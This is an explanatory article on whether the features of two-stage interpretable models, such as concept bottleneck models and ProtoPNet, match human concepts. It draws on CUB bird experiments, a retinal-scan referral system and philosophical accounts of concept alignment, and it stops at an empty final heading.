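# Do the features of two-stage interpretable models match human concepts?

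## What is a two-stage interpretable model?

A two-stage interpretable model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. First, a neural network called the extractor turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a short list of features with familiar names ("black wing", "large body"). Then a much simpler model called the head computes the prediction from those features alone. The head can be a weighted sum, a set of rules or a small decision tree, so that a person can follow it. A doctor or biologist who doubts the prediction can inspect the list of features, whereas an ordinary deep network offers little to inspect because it computes its answer from pixels through millions of learned numbers.

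In symbols, x is the raw input, c the list of true concept values and y the quantity to predict. The extractor g computes concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the head f computes the prediction ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). The prediction depends on x only through the concept scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) contrast this design with networks that predict concepts as a side task. In those networks, editing a concept score does not change the prediction, because the prediction does not depend on the score. If the head receives both the concept scores and the raw input, editing a score does change the prediction, but the raw input may also contain information about that concept, so nobody can change the concept in isolation.

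### A bird, three scores and one correction

Suppose a model must tell ravens from crows. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) also uses this pair of species as an illustration, but the numbers in this example are invented. The extractor receives a photograph and outputs three scores between 0 and 1. The head multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total s into a probability of "raven" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

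| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plumage | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Large body | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Thick beak | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Constant | | | −3.50 | −3.50 |
| Total s | | | −0.55 | 2.65 |
| Probability of raven | | | 37% | 93% |

The model's answer is "crow". A birder sees that the bird is large and replaces the score of 0.20 with 1. The total rises by 4.0 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the answer becomes "raven". This replacement is called an intervention. Only the head runs again, not the extractor, so the other two scores don't change.

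Real models need a few more conventions. Many heads take logits, the unbounded numbers that the logistic function converts into probabilities, and a logit has no "true" value to copy in. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. They also correct related attributes together, since a person who can name a wing's colour can settle "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour at once. If part of the bird isn't visible in the photograph, they set the corrected values for that part to 0.

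A two-stage model is meant to let people inspect and correct predictions through concepts they already use, though how much a successful correction proves about the features is a separate question. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee x-ray together with a model. She can check whether the model scored the joint space as narrow, overwrite a "bone spur" score that came from an artefact in the image, and find out whether the grade would have been lower with a normal joint space. These steps only examine or change values inside the model. Swelling, for example, may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a swelling score can then improve the prediction, although treating the swelling would leave the arthritis as it was.

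### Concepts labelled by people, and the CUB birds

In the oldest family of two-stage models, people supply the concepts. Koh and colleagues cite forerunners from 2009 that recognised faces and animals, which end-to-end networks later overtook in accuracy. Their own model, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), starts from an existing image network. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty for any difference between a neuron's output and the human label. Only the training images need concept labels, because the extractor predicts the labels for new images.

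Much of the evidence about such models comes from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls it the standard dataset for studying CBMs. According to the technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, its makers collected the images through Flickr's search and filtered them by showing each one to several users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour.

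Experiments usually keep 112 of the 312 attributes, following Koh and colleagues, who found the original labels noisy. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, had supplied each label, and some workers saw a red belly where others saw a rufous one. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species have. The remaining labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual bird in the picture, which complicates any test of whether a score depends on visible evidence. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a large photograph collection on which developers often pretrain image networks, so an extractor's pretraining may have included some of the test images. Inception-v3,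 the extractor that Koh and colleagues used for CUB, was pretrained on ImageNet.

Researchers usually measure the first stage by concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the concept scores predict correctly on held-out images. On CUB, the three kinds of CBM that Koh and colleagues trained reach about 97%. But accuracy alone makes weak extractors look good on CUB, because by their count an attribute is absent about nine times for every time it is present. An extractor that output "absent" for everything would score roughly 90%. Koh and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a small model that tries to recover the concepts from the activations of an ordinary network, and it reached about 91%. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct absences, separates the bottleneck models (0.92) from the probe (0.77) more clearly, and it shows that the bottleneck models' extractors have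 learned something real about the labels.

### Which training lets the task reshape the features?

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting g and f, and the differences matter for what a score ends up meaning.

Independent training fits the two stages separately. The extractor learns to predict the concept labels from images, and the head learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. The head first receives the extractor's imperfect scores at test time.

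Sequential training fits the extractor in the same way and freezes it. The head then learns from the extractor's actual scores, so it can adjust for recurring errors in them, for instance by giving little weight to an attribute the extractor often gets wrong.

Joint training fits both at once by minimising a single sum,

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Here the error in the final prediction flows back through the head into the extractor and alters it. Joint training is the only one of the three in which the task loss can reshape the features. If a slightly distorted "black wing" score helps to tell two species apart, the extractor gains by distorting it, up to the point where the concept penalty outweighs the benefit. As λ goes to 0 the model turns into an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle; as λ grows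 without limit it approaches the sequential model.

This freedom improves accuracy on CUB. The independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues misidentify the species in about 24% of test images, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model used λ = 0.01, and its concept error was 3.1%, compared with 3.4% for the other two, so any change the task loss made to the scores did not reduce concept accuracy. The same λ was too low for their other task, grading knee x-rays by ten clinical concepts, where the joint model learned concepts that matched the radiologists' labels less well.

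Developers also choose whether to pass soft or hard scores between the stages. A soft score is a number between 0 and 1, and a hard score is that number rounded to 0 or 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that hard scores prevent leakage of extra information but make predictions somewhat worse.

### Other sources of features

A plain CBM loses accuracy when its concept list lacks information that the task requires, as most lists do. Concept embedding models (CEMs), proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, give the head more information about each concept. For each concept, the extractor computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" (v⁺) and one for "absent" (v⁻), and a scoring function uses the pair to compute a probability p that the concept is present. The model then represents the concept as the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. The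 head, a linear layer, takes all the mixed vectors as input, while the user sees only the probabilities. If a concept is present but p is 0.1, the user can intervene by setting p to 1, which changes the mixture from 0.1v⁺ + 0.9v⁻ to v⁺. Training includes random corrections of this kind to prepare the head for them. Both vectors depend on the image, so even after a correction the head receives information about the image beyond whether the concept is present.

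A two-stage model can also be built from a network that is already trained. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) looks for the layer from which each concept is easiest to predict, using concept labels for only some of the training images (15 per species on CUB). It then fits a decision tree or a logistic regression to reproduce the network's own answers from the predicted concepts. The resulting two-stage model is an approximate description of the original network.

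Some families of two-stage models don't use concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image to prototypes. A convolutional network converts a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing one region. The model stores ten prototype vectors per species, 2,000 in all for CUB. For each prototype, it finds the closest region and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Closer matches score higher. A linear head adds up the scores for each species. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for a clay-colored sparrow's head scores 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447, which favours the correct species.

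ProtoPNet trains on images labelled only by species. Chen and colleagues first train the network and the prototypes with the head fixed, then replace each prototype with the nearest region vector from a training image of the same species, and finally tune the head. After the replacement, each feature is represented by a training patch instead of a name, and the user judges what the patch has in common with the new bird. The task loss shapes these features from the start, along with terms that pull regions towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species.

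A decision tree can also take a network's features directly as input. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán cut a small trained network after its last convolutional layer, which has 400 outputs, and train a tree to replace the remaining layers. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, the best tree has 12 leaves and misclassifies 11.7% of test images, about one percentage point more than the network. The tree is easy to draw, but its tests are harder to read because each one uses a weighted sum of many outputs, 122 of them at the root. Trees that test one output at a time had error rates above 21% and grew to thousands of nodes. None of the 400 outputs has a name, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that the precise meaning of such a feature is difficult to understand,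 though they can map the region of the image that each one depends on.

The same architecture appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward which action to take. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes agents that extract objects from video frames, compute relations between them such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree or a set of rules. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves the choice of features to a vision-language model, a system that takes both images and text. For a skiing game, it chose the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's horizontal speed. The vision-language model also writes code to measure these features, and a small convolutional network learns to imitate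 the code because the network runs faster. A decision tree that tests one feature at each branch then steers the skier. The label "gate position" fits the small network's output only if the code is right and the network imitates it closely. This method also requires trusting feature names that a machine supplied.

### Three claims inside the word "interpretable"

Someone who calls a two-stage model interpretable may mean that its head is readable, that its features match the concepts they are named after, or that people understand the extractor's computation. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

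Readability is a property of f, and it varies more than the general description suggests. For CUB, Koh and colleagues use a linear head with 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of the 112 concepts with the 200 species. For the knee x-rays, their head is a small three-layer neural network. The clothing tree has a compact head, but its inputs have no names.

Whether the features deserve their names depends on the match between the scores ĉ and the true concepts. If they don't match, Koh and colleagues expect no meaningful result from intervening to correct the scores. They estimate the match with concept accuracy, but grant that a model can achieve high accuracy on a skewed validation set through spurious correlations.

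The training procedures above don't address how the extractor g computes its output. The concept loss compares that output with a label, so any computation that produces the right output satisfies it equally well. Accounts of why these models count as interpretable tend to omit this point. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its decision layer is simple and linear, its decisions rest solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. None of these reasons concerns how the convolutional network comes to place one patch near another. The skiing paper requires the decision-making model to have intelligible inputs and an interpretable decision process, but it also sets no requirements for the network that produces those inputs.

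In the bird example, the readable head shows how a large-body score of 0.20 shifted the answer towards "crow". If the feature matches its name, 0.20 is an estimate of the bird's size rather than, for instance, how much of the frame the bird fills. Neither the head nor the feature's meaning shows how the model computed 0.20 from the pixels of a large bird.

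## Does a readable second stage make the whole model interpretable?

A critic of two-stage models can accept that the head is perfectly clear and still deny that the model as a whole is interpretable. The argument has four premises.

1. People explain a prediction by pointing to feature values. The answer was "crow" because the large-body score was 0.20.
2. A neural network computed that value from pixels, and nobody has explained how.
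3. The value supports the explanation only if the feature means what its name suggests. If it doesn't, "crow, because the bird is small" may be false, however easy the sum is to follow.
4. The head contains no evidence about what a feature means. If someone shuffled the names, it would compute the same predictions.

So the explanation is only as good as a separate claim about the extractor. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that concept prediction in a standard CBM is a black box, and that the model is interpretable only on the "strong and often unjustified" assumption that concepts mean what their names suggest. A score named "has stripes" might depend on a texture or background that often appears with stripes.

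A critic can draw the modest conclusion from these premises that someone has to supply evidence about the features. A more sweeping conclusion is that the two-stage design gains nothing, because it only moves the opaque part of the model into the extractor.

### A classifier that copies its own answer

A readable head is not enough to show that a model is interpretable, because any classifier can be rewritten to have one without losing accuracy. Let h be any image classifier that outputs a probability for each of the 200 CUB species. Let the extractor be g(x) = h(x), call its 200 outputs "concepts", and let the head copy them, so that f(c) = c. Then f(g(x)) = h(x) for every photograph. The head is easy to read, since it gives each "concept" a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all the others.

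Real systems come close to this construction. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) start from what they call a degenerate decision tree, which has one root and one leaf per class. Each leaf holds the weights that the network's last layer already used for that class, and the tree picks the leaf with the largest score, exactly as the last layer did. They use this tree only as a step towards deeper ones, but it shows that an unchanged network can accurately be called a decision tree.

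The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) includes a medical example among its interpretable hybrid models. A first network learns to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in patches of a brain scan, and outputs a map of disease probabilities. A second network then classifies the patient from the map. A neurologist can use the map to see where the first network found signs of disease, but not what those signs were, because the feature at each location is itself a probability of disease.

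Forbidding any feature that is identical to a class does not stop the extractor g from encoding the answer in its features. Eight yes-or-no features have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so a developer could assign each of the 200 species its own eight-digit code, train g to output the digits, and decode them with a decision tree that has eight tests per path. No single digit identifies a species, and "digit 3 is on" means only that the bird belongs to some arbitrary list of species. If the developer then names digit 3 "thick beak", the model looks like a CBM, and only evidence about the extractor can show that the name is false.

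Requiring features to match their names doesn't exclude every uninterpretable model either. In the copying model, the feature named "raven" matches the concept of a raven as well as the classifier recognises ravens, but it doesn't explain the answer because it only repeats it. The features must therefore also be things that a person could judge without knowing the answer and would accept as reasons for it.

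Even with sensible concepts, the first stage of a model trained on CUB could settle the answer itself. Every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so an extractor could recognise the species first and then look up its attributes in an internal table. An ordinary network names the species correctly in 82.5% of test images, and on those images the lookup would get every concept right. If the species it confuses share 85% of their attributes (an assumed figure), the lookup's overall concept accuracy would be 0.825 + 0.175 × 0.85, or about 97%, which is what the real bottleneck models reach. Concept accuracy on CUB therefore can't rule out that trained CBMs work by lookup, though this arithmetic doesn't show that they do.

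### What Lipton and Rudin ask of a feature

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three properties that people conflate under the word "transparency". A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution.

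The copying head is simulatable, but the objection is about whether it is decomposable. Lipton notes that decomposability requires each input to be interpretable, which disqualifies some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". The inputs to a two-stage model's head are heavily engineered, since they are the outputs of a neural network. A linear head over them is decomposable only if someone can establish what they mean. Later taxonomies kept this requirement. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires every input to be readily interpretable, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties.

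Lipton also doubts that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in general. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, whereas the deep network takes raw inputs whose meaning is plain. A two-stage model uses a deep network to turn raw inputs into features and a simple model to predict from those features, so it has the difficulties of both unless the features are sound. Even with sound features, a weight such as the one on "thick beak" needs careful reading, because it depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination can have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

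Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading advocate of building models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such explanations can be wrong. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation in which race was important and, by their account, wrongly inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. A readable second stage avoids this kind of error because the contributions it displays are the ones that produced the prediction, but the features can still be misnamed.

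Rudin and colleagues generally prefer "fully interpretable" models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, for tables of meaningful variables such as age or number of past strokes. They ask for less interpretability with images, because single pixels mean little and neural networks currently perform best. For images, they recommend networks that compare cases or keep separate concepts in separate parts, and that give people a visual understanding of intermediate computations. They cite CBMs among methods that gain substantial interpretability without losing accuracy, although the CBMs of Koh and colleagues lost some accuracy on CUB.

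By their comparative definition, an interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. A CBM with sound features meets that standard even if its extractor remains opaque. The copying model doesn't, because it is no easier to understand than the classifier it copies. On this view, a two-stage model for images can be partially interpretable, to a degree that depends on its features.

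### People cannot explain how they see red

Defenders of two-stage models can answer that every explanation leaves something unexplained. When a radiologist reports that a joint space is narrow, her colleagues accept this as a reason for the diagnosis without asking how her visual cortex works. Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that people may use different processes to decide and to explain their decisions. If unexplained perception made a judgement uninterpretable, no human diagnosis would be interpretable.

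This is a good answer to anyone who demands a full account of the extractor before calling the model interpretable. But colleagues have further reasons to accept the radiologist's word. They learned the same terms from similar images, can look at this x-ray themselves, and know roughly when people misjudge a joint. We have no comparable reasons to trust an extractor until somebody tests it. Lipton notes that people can hand a task to a model without expected loss if it makes mistakes where humans also make them, but that supervision may always help if it fails on cases humans find easy. Convolutional networks do fail on such cases, because changes too small for a person to see can make them misclassify an image.

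People's stated reasons aren't always trustworthy either. Lipton cites college admissions decisions that officials attributed to qualities such as "leadership", when journalists and social scientists found that these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. If we hold models to the same standard as people, their explanations don't have to describe a mechanism, but they still need supporting evidence.

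### A name makes a feature testable

Named scores can be checked against what they claim to measure. If a model gives a thin-beaked bird a "thick beak" score of 0.95, a birder can object that the score is wrong, but an activation of 0.60 in an unnamed hidden unit makes no claim to dispute. In discussing a legal right to explanation, Lipton asks for reasoning in falsifiable propositions, with a natural way to contest them and change the decision. Named scores can provide both, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but someone still has to test whether the scores match their names.

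Wan and colleagues did run such a test. Their deeper trees group classes whose last-layer weights are similar, and they use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to suggest what each group has in common. For a node that appeared to separate animals from vehicles, they tested photographs of kinds of object absent from the training data, such as elephants, and found that most went to the correct side. The eight-digit code described above would have no correct answer for a new species, so success on unseen classes is evidence that a feature is more than a memorised list of classes.

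The test has limits. Wan and colleagues found candidate names for every node in the tree for a ten-class dataset, but for only some nodes in the tree for ImageNet's thousand classes. They also found that the decisions depend on context, shape and colour as well as the type of object. An image of an elephant could therefore reach the "animal" side partly because of the grass in it. Their claim that these trees are "as interpretable as decision trees" is fair for the sequence of decisions, but a neural network still makes each decision.

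Colamonaco and colleagues try to make the meaning of each concept name explicit. Their model keeps a table of prototypes, each an image part with a list of the concepts it shows. The concept "red" is active when part of a new image resembles a prototype whose list includes red. A user can correct a list or delete a misleading prototype. But a neural network measures the resemblance by comparing numerical encodings of the two image parts. A red wing and a red prototype may have similar encodings because of colour, shape or lighting, so the same objection applies to this measure of similarity.

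### Many small questions in place of one

A readable second stage leaves open how the first stage judges each feature, but that may be a smaller question than how a model reaches its final answer. Identifying a raven takes expertise, while almost anyone can tell whether a bird is black. If a model's answer rests on plumage, size and beak, more people can check it and say which part went wrong.

This benefit depends on choosing features that are simpler than the answer. Wing colour is simpler than species, but the probability of Alzheimer's disease in a patch of brain is hardly simpler than the diagnosis. The number of concepts also matters. If each of 112 concepts were correct 97% of the time, with independent errors, the whole list would be correct for only 0.97¹¹², or about 3%, of images. The true share on CUB is probably higher because errors are unlikely to be independent, since confusing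 two species can make several scores wrong together. But the usual accuracy figure doesn't show how often a user can rely on the complete list. Checking each score also amounts to checking the prediction only if the scores carry no information beyond what their names describe.

### A tissue map that a clinician can check

The case for the two-stage design is strongest when people can compare the intermediate output directly with the input. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, which the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyzes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light.

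The first network divides the scan into 15 classes covering anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. It was trained on 877 scans, each with tissue labelled by hand on about three of its 128 slices. The second network receives only the resulting map and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation. It was trained on maps of 14,884 scans. Because the second network is also deep, the system has no readable head and isn't a two-stage model in the strict sense. It is the reverse of the copying classifier, and any interpretability it has comes from the features passed between the two networks.

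Each label on the map applies to a particular place, so a clinician can compare the map with the scan and judge whether an area marked as fluid looks like fluid. This is a more specific check than judging a single score for a whole photograph. The map shows what the second network received, but not how the first network chose the labels or how the second weighed them, so DeepMind overstated somewhat when it described the map as giving eyecare professionals insight into the system's "thinking".

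Using the map as an intermediate step did not measurably reduce accuracy. On 997 test patients, De Fauw and colleagues compared the system's recommendations with the referral that each patient's later records justified. The system was wrong in 5.5% of cases, as was a single-stage network that predicted the referral directly from the scan. The two best retina specialists, working from the scan alone, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%.

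The researchers used the map, which a single-stage network would not have had, to find a fault when they tried scans from another manufacturer's device. The referral error rate rose to 46.6% on 116 patients, and the map showed that the first network had marked unfamiliar-looking structures as additional retinal layers. The system runs five separately trained copies of the first network, and their maps now differed strongly from one another. The researchers marked up 152 scans from the new device and retrained only the first network. The system then made 4 errors in 116 cases, or 3.4%.

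In the same experiment, good maps on the first device did not guarantee good maps on the second. A clinician who checks one map and finds it correct therefore learns about that scan, and about other scans only to the extent that they resemble it.

A clinician cannot always tell whether a map is correct. De Fauw and colleagues note that parts of a scan can be ambiguous, with several equally plausible tissue types. The five copies of the segmentation network may then produce different maps, which shows the uncertainty but does not resolve it. Each map also allows only one label per pixel, and other diseases may require information that it leaves out. The researchers suggest adding continuous features such as inflammatory reaction, though a clinician might find a graded value harder to judge by eye than a patch of fluid.

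Checking also takes experts' time, and the system was built because experts are scarce. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or modify the result afterwards. Their example is also a medical segmentation, of the chambers of the heart. The retinal map fits that exemption when a clinician looks at it, but nobody may look at it if the system sorts patients automatically.

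Later work tested the system's referrals more than its tissue maps. The HERMES trial used the system on scans from high-street optometrists and enrolled patients from September 2020 to February 2023, according to its ISRCTN trial registry entry, *Use of telemedicine and artificial intelligence* (2020). Its randomised part compared ordinary referral with remote review by hospital specialists. A linked observational part compared the algorithm's referral decisions with those of the Moorfields Reading Centre. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025) reports the trial's results. The registered outcomes for the algorithm are accuracy of diagnosis and referral, speed, reliability of the service and modelled costs. None of them measures whether the tissue maps were correct or whether clinicians who saw a map caught more bad referrals,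 so even excellent results would not show whether being able to inspect the maps is useful.

Other researchers have used retinal segmentation on its own as a measurement. In *Quantitative Analysis of OCT for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration Using Deep Learning*, Moraes, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied an algorithm to scans from a Moorfields database that included 2,473 first-treated eyes, and aimed to make the raw segmentations openly available.

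### Which version of the objection survives?

Splitting a model at an inspectable point can help even when the first stage is opaque. When De Fauw and colleagues used their model with a new scanner, the split let them find a fault and repair one stage without retraining the other. They did not need to understand how the first network recognises tissue.

Anyone who calls a two-stage model interpretable is making a claim about its features, and a readable second stage is not enough evidence for that claim. The available evidence varies by feature. A clinician can compare a fluid label with the scan. A birder can check "thick beak" against a photo, but a high average score on CUB doesn't show whether the extractor used the beak or recognised the species. A patch labelled with a probability of Alzheimer's disease may show nothing visible to compare with the label.

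## When does a learned feature match a human concept?

A score called "thick beak" can match the human concept of a thick beak more or less closely. Concept accuracy measures only the loosest match, where the score agrees with human labels on the test images. A closer match would also require the score to agree with human labels on unfamiliar images and to rely on the same evidence people use. An even closer match would require that the score not depend on other concepts and that it play the same part in the model's reasoning as the concept does in a person's.

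### From the same verdicts to the same role

A score can agree with the labels on a test set by accident. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a set of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A feature that detects orange would agree with every "basketball" label, but would mistake a pumpkin for a basketball. An extractor that recognises a bird's species and looks up its attributes is limited in a similar way, because it has entries only for the 200 species in CUB.

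A network and a person can agree on new images while relying on different evidence. Freiesleben considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define them, other cues that people use (such as shoelaces), textures that people ignore, or accidents of the dataset such as the background. Sweaters have a typical texture, so a network that relies on it would also recognise most sweaters in new photographs. A person relies more on shape, so the two would disagree only about unusual images that separate texture from shape, such as a photograph of a knitted blanket or one with carefully chosen noise added. In a well-known example, noise too faint for people to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben argues that the animal's shape should have overruled any gibbon-like texture.

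A score can also respond to both the right evidence and something else. Suppose a "thick beak" score passes 0.5 only when the beak is thick, but reaches 0.95 for black birds with thick beaks and 0.75 for brown ones. The beak alone determines whether the score passes 0.5, but the score also depends on plumage, and the head receives the score itself rather than a yes-or-no answer. A beak score is independent of plumage if it stays the same when the plumage changes and the beak does not. The two concepts can still be correlated in nature. Ravens have black plumage and thick beaks, so even a perfect beak score will tend to be high for black birds.

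Even scores that are independent in this way may not affect one another as the concepts do. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of hot metal. A person knows that heating the metal changes its colour. A model might have one variable that tracks temperature and another that tracks colour, both perfectly, with no link between them. If a user raises the temperature variable, the colour variable does not change. A standard CBM has this limitation by design, so its users have to correct related scores together.

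These kinds of match can't be strictly ranked from weaker to stronger. Freiesleben mentions Florian Boge's "functional concept proxy", a representation that plays a concept's role in inference in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A feature could therefore play the right role in one task and still misclassify cases in another.

### Detecting a concept and using it

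Freiesleben starts from two things that concepts let us do, rather than from a definition of a concept. They let us sort objects into those a concept applies to and those it doesn't. They also let us perform tasks, as when a child who has learned addition solves sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees, since the child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

He derives two conditions from these roles. Part of a model represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. He means representation in the scientific sense, as when the variable m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, and makes no claim about minds.

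Given these conditions, he doubts the common belief that ordinary networks store human concepts in single units. Much of the evidence for it comes from network dissection, which compares the region where a unit is active with the region that people have marked as, say, a wheel. The best examples overlapped by only about 30% (the shared area divided by the combined area), and the researchers counted 4% or more as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the same group later removed units, performance on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

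A CBM meets the second condition more easily because its predictions pass through the named scores. Setting "thick beak" to 0 changes the total for each species by a known amount. But this doesn't establish that the concept itself affects the prediction, because the score may measure something else. If a "basketball" score really detects orange, setting it to 0 removes the contribution of orange. Other scores may also carry information about the beak, which the head can still use when the beak score is 0.

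### Alignment as a game with knobs

Marconato and colleagues define alignment by modelling two observers of the same input, a machine and a particular person. If the input is a photograph of a bird, factors in the world, such as the bird's size and the light falling on it, produce the photograph. The machine converts it into concept scores, and the person converts it into her own concepts, which may differ from the underlying factors. For example, most people can see that a ripe apple is red but can't describe the biological processes that ripened it.

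The person then plays a game to name the machine's scores. She has one knob for each of her concepts and a display of the scores. When she turns the "beak thickness" knob, the bird in the picture changes, and she watches how the scores change. If she can work out which score responds to the knob and predict how it will respond next time, she can name that score "beak thickness".

In symbols, let h₁, h₂ and so on be her concepts. Each score ĉⱼ that is meant to be interpretable must have the form

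ĉⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), nⱼ),

where π(j) picks out one human concept for score j, nⱼ is independent noise, and μⱼ is a function that must satisfy two conditions.

The first condition is that each score ĉⱼ depends on only one concept, h_π(j). If h_π(j) is held fixed, intervening on any other concept must not change ĉⱼ. Each concept also needs at least one score. Two scores may share a concept, as when a model records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

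The second condition is monotonicity. Averaged over the noise, the score must always rise or always fall as the concept increases. This keeps the relation simple enough for a person to anticipate.

Researchers call a representation that meets the first condition "disentangled", and Marconato and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to their formal definition of disentanglement. Alignment is stricter because it also requires the second condition. Suppose a body-length score is 0.7 for a 10-centimetre bird, 0.1 for a 20-centimetre bird and 0.9 for a 30-centimetre bird. If only length affects the score, it is disentangled, but someone who varied the length would see the score fall and then rise, and could not tell what it measured. In the worst case, several lengths share the same score, and nobody could recover the length from it.

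The definition's monotonicity condition allows a score to fall as its concept increases. A "thick beak" score that drops steadily as the beak thickens is therefore aligned under this definition, even though it might get every label wrong. The definition concerns whether a person could find the right name for a score by experiment. A CBM's scores already have names, so its users also need π to lead to the concept in the name and the score to rise with that concept.

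Some concepts need several numbers. A model may store an object's position as two coordinates or as a distance and an angle, and a person might follow either. Marconato and colleagues therefore let scores mix within a block, such as position, if a person can follow the conversion. They don't let scores mix across blocks, because a block that combined nose shape with sky colour would be much harder to name. They accept that what people can follow is a psychological question and suggest answering it with user studies.

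Testing alignment directly requires changing one concept at a time. This is easy with computer-generated images, where a program can thicken a bird's beak and leave everything else alone. With photographs, researchers must edit the picture or compare different birds, which usually differ in more than their beaks. Marconato and colleagues propose measuring the two conditions separately, for example by checking how much each score changes when other concepts change, and whether larger changes in the concept it represents produce larger changes in the score. They also report that no existing metric suits concepts that influence one another, such as temperature and colour.

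### Whose concept?

If the definition of a match refers to a particular person's concepts, a feature can match one person's concept without matching another's. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to her patient, and that a colour-blind observer may not be able to distinguish some colours that have separate labels.

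Vague concepts are harder to match, because people who share a word may draw its boundary in different places. No particular length makes a bird "large", for example. A score that rises monotonically with size can match everyone's idea of which of two birds is larger, but a yes-or-no label requires a cutoff. If two competent birders disagree about 10% of photographs, any yes-or-no feature will match only one of them on each of those photographs, so its average agreement with the pair can't exceed 95%, however good the extractor is. A majority vote, such as the one Koh and colleagues applied to CUB's labels, gives the feature a single target but hides the disagreement.

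The disagreement also makes intermediate scores ambiguous. A "large body" score of 0.6 might mean that the bird is fairly large, that 60% of people would call it large, or that the extractor is unsure because a branch hides the tail. A user who wants to correct the score would respond differently in each case. Training on yes-or-no labels doesn't settle which interpretation is right unless the developer decides whose labels to use and what a fractional score means.

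Marconato and colleagues conclude that approximate alignment can be enough, since people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. How much misalignment is tolerable depends on the application. Alignment may also be unnecessary for concepts, or values of concepts, that never appear in an explanation. In a model that grades apples, for example, red needs to match the human concept, but blue probably doesn't. When one person's meaning matters, the researchers suggest training the extractor on general labels first and then adjusting it with a few labels from that person. They treat the cost of collecting such labels as an open problem.

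### Correct predictions do not fix meanings

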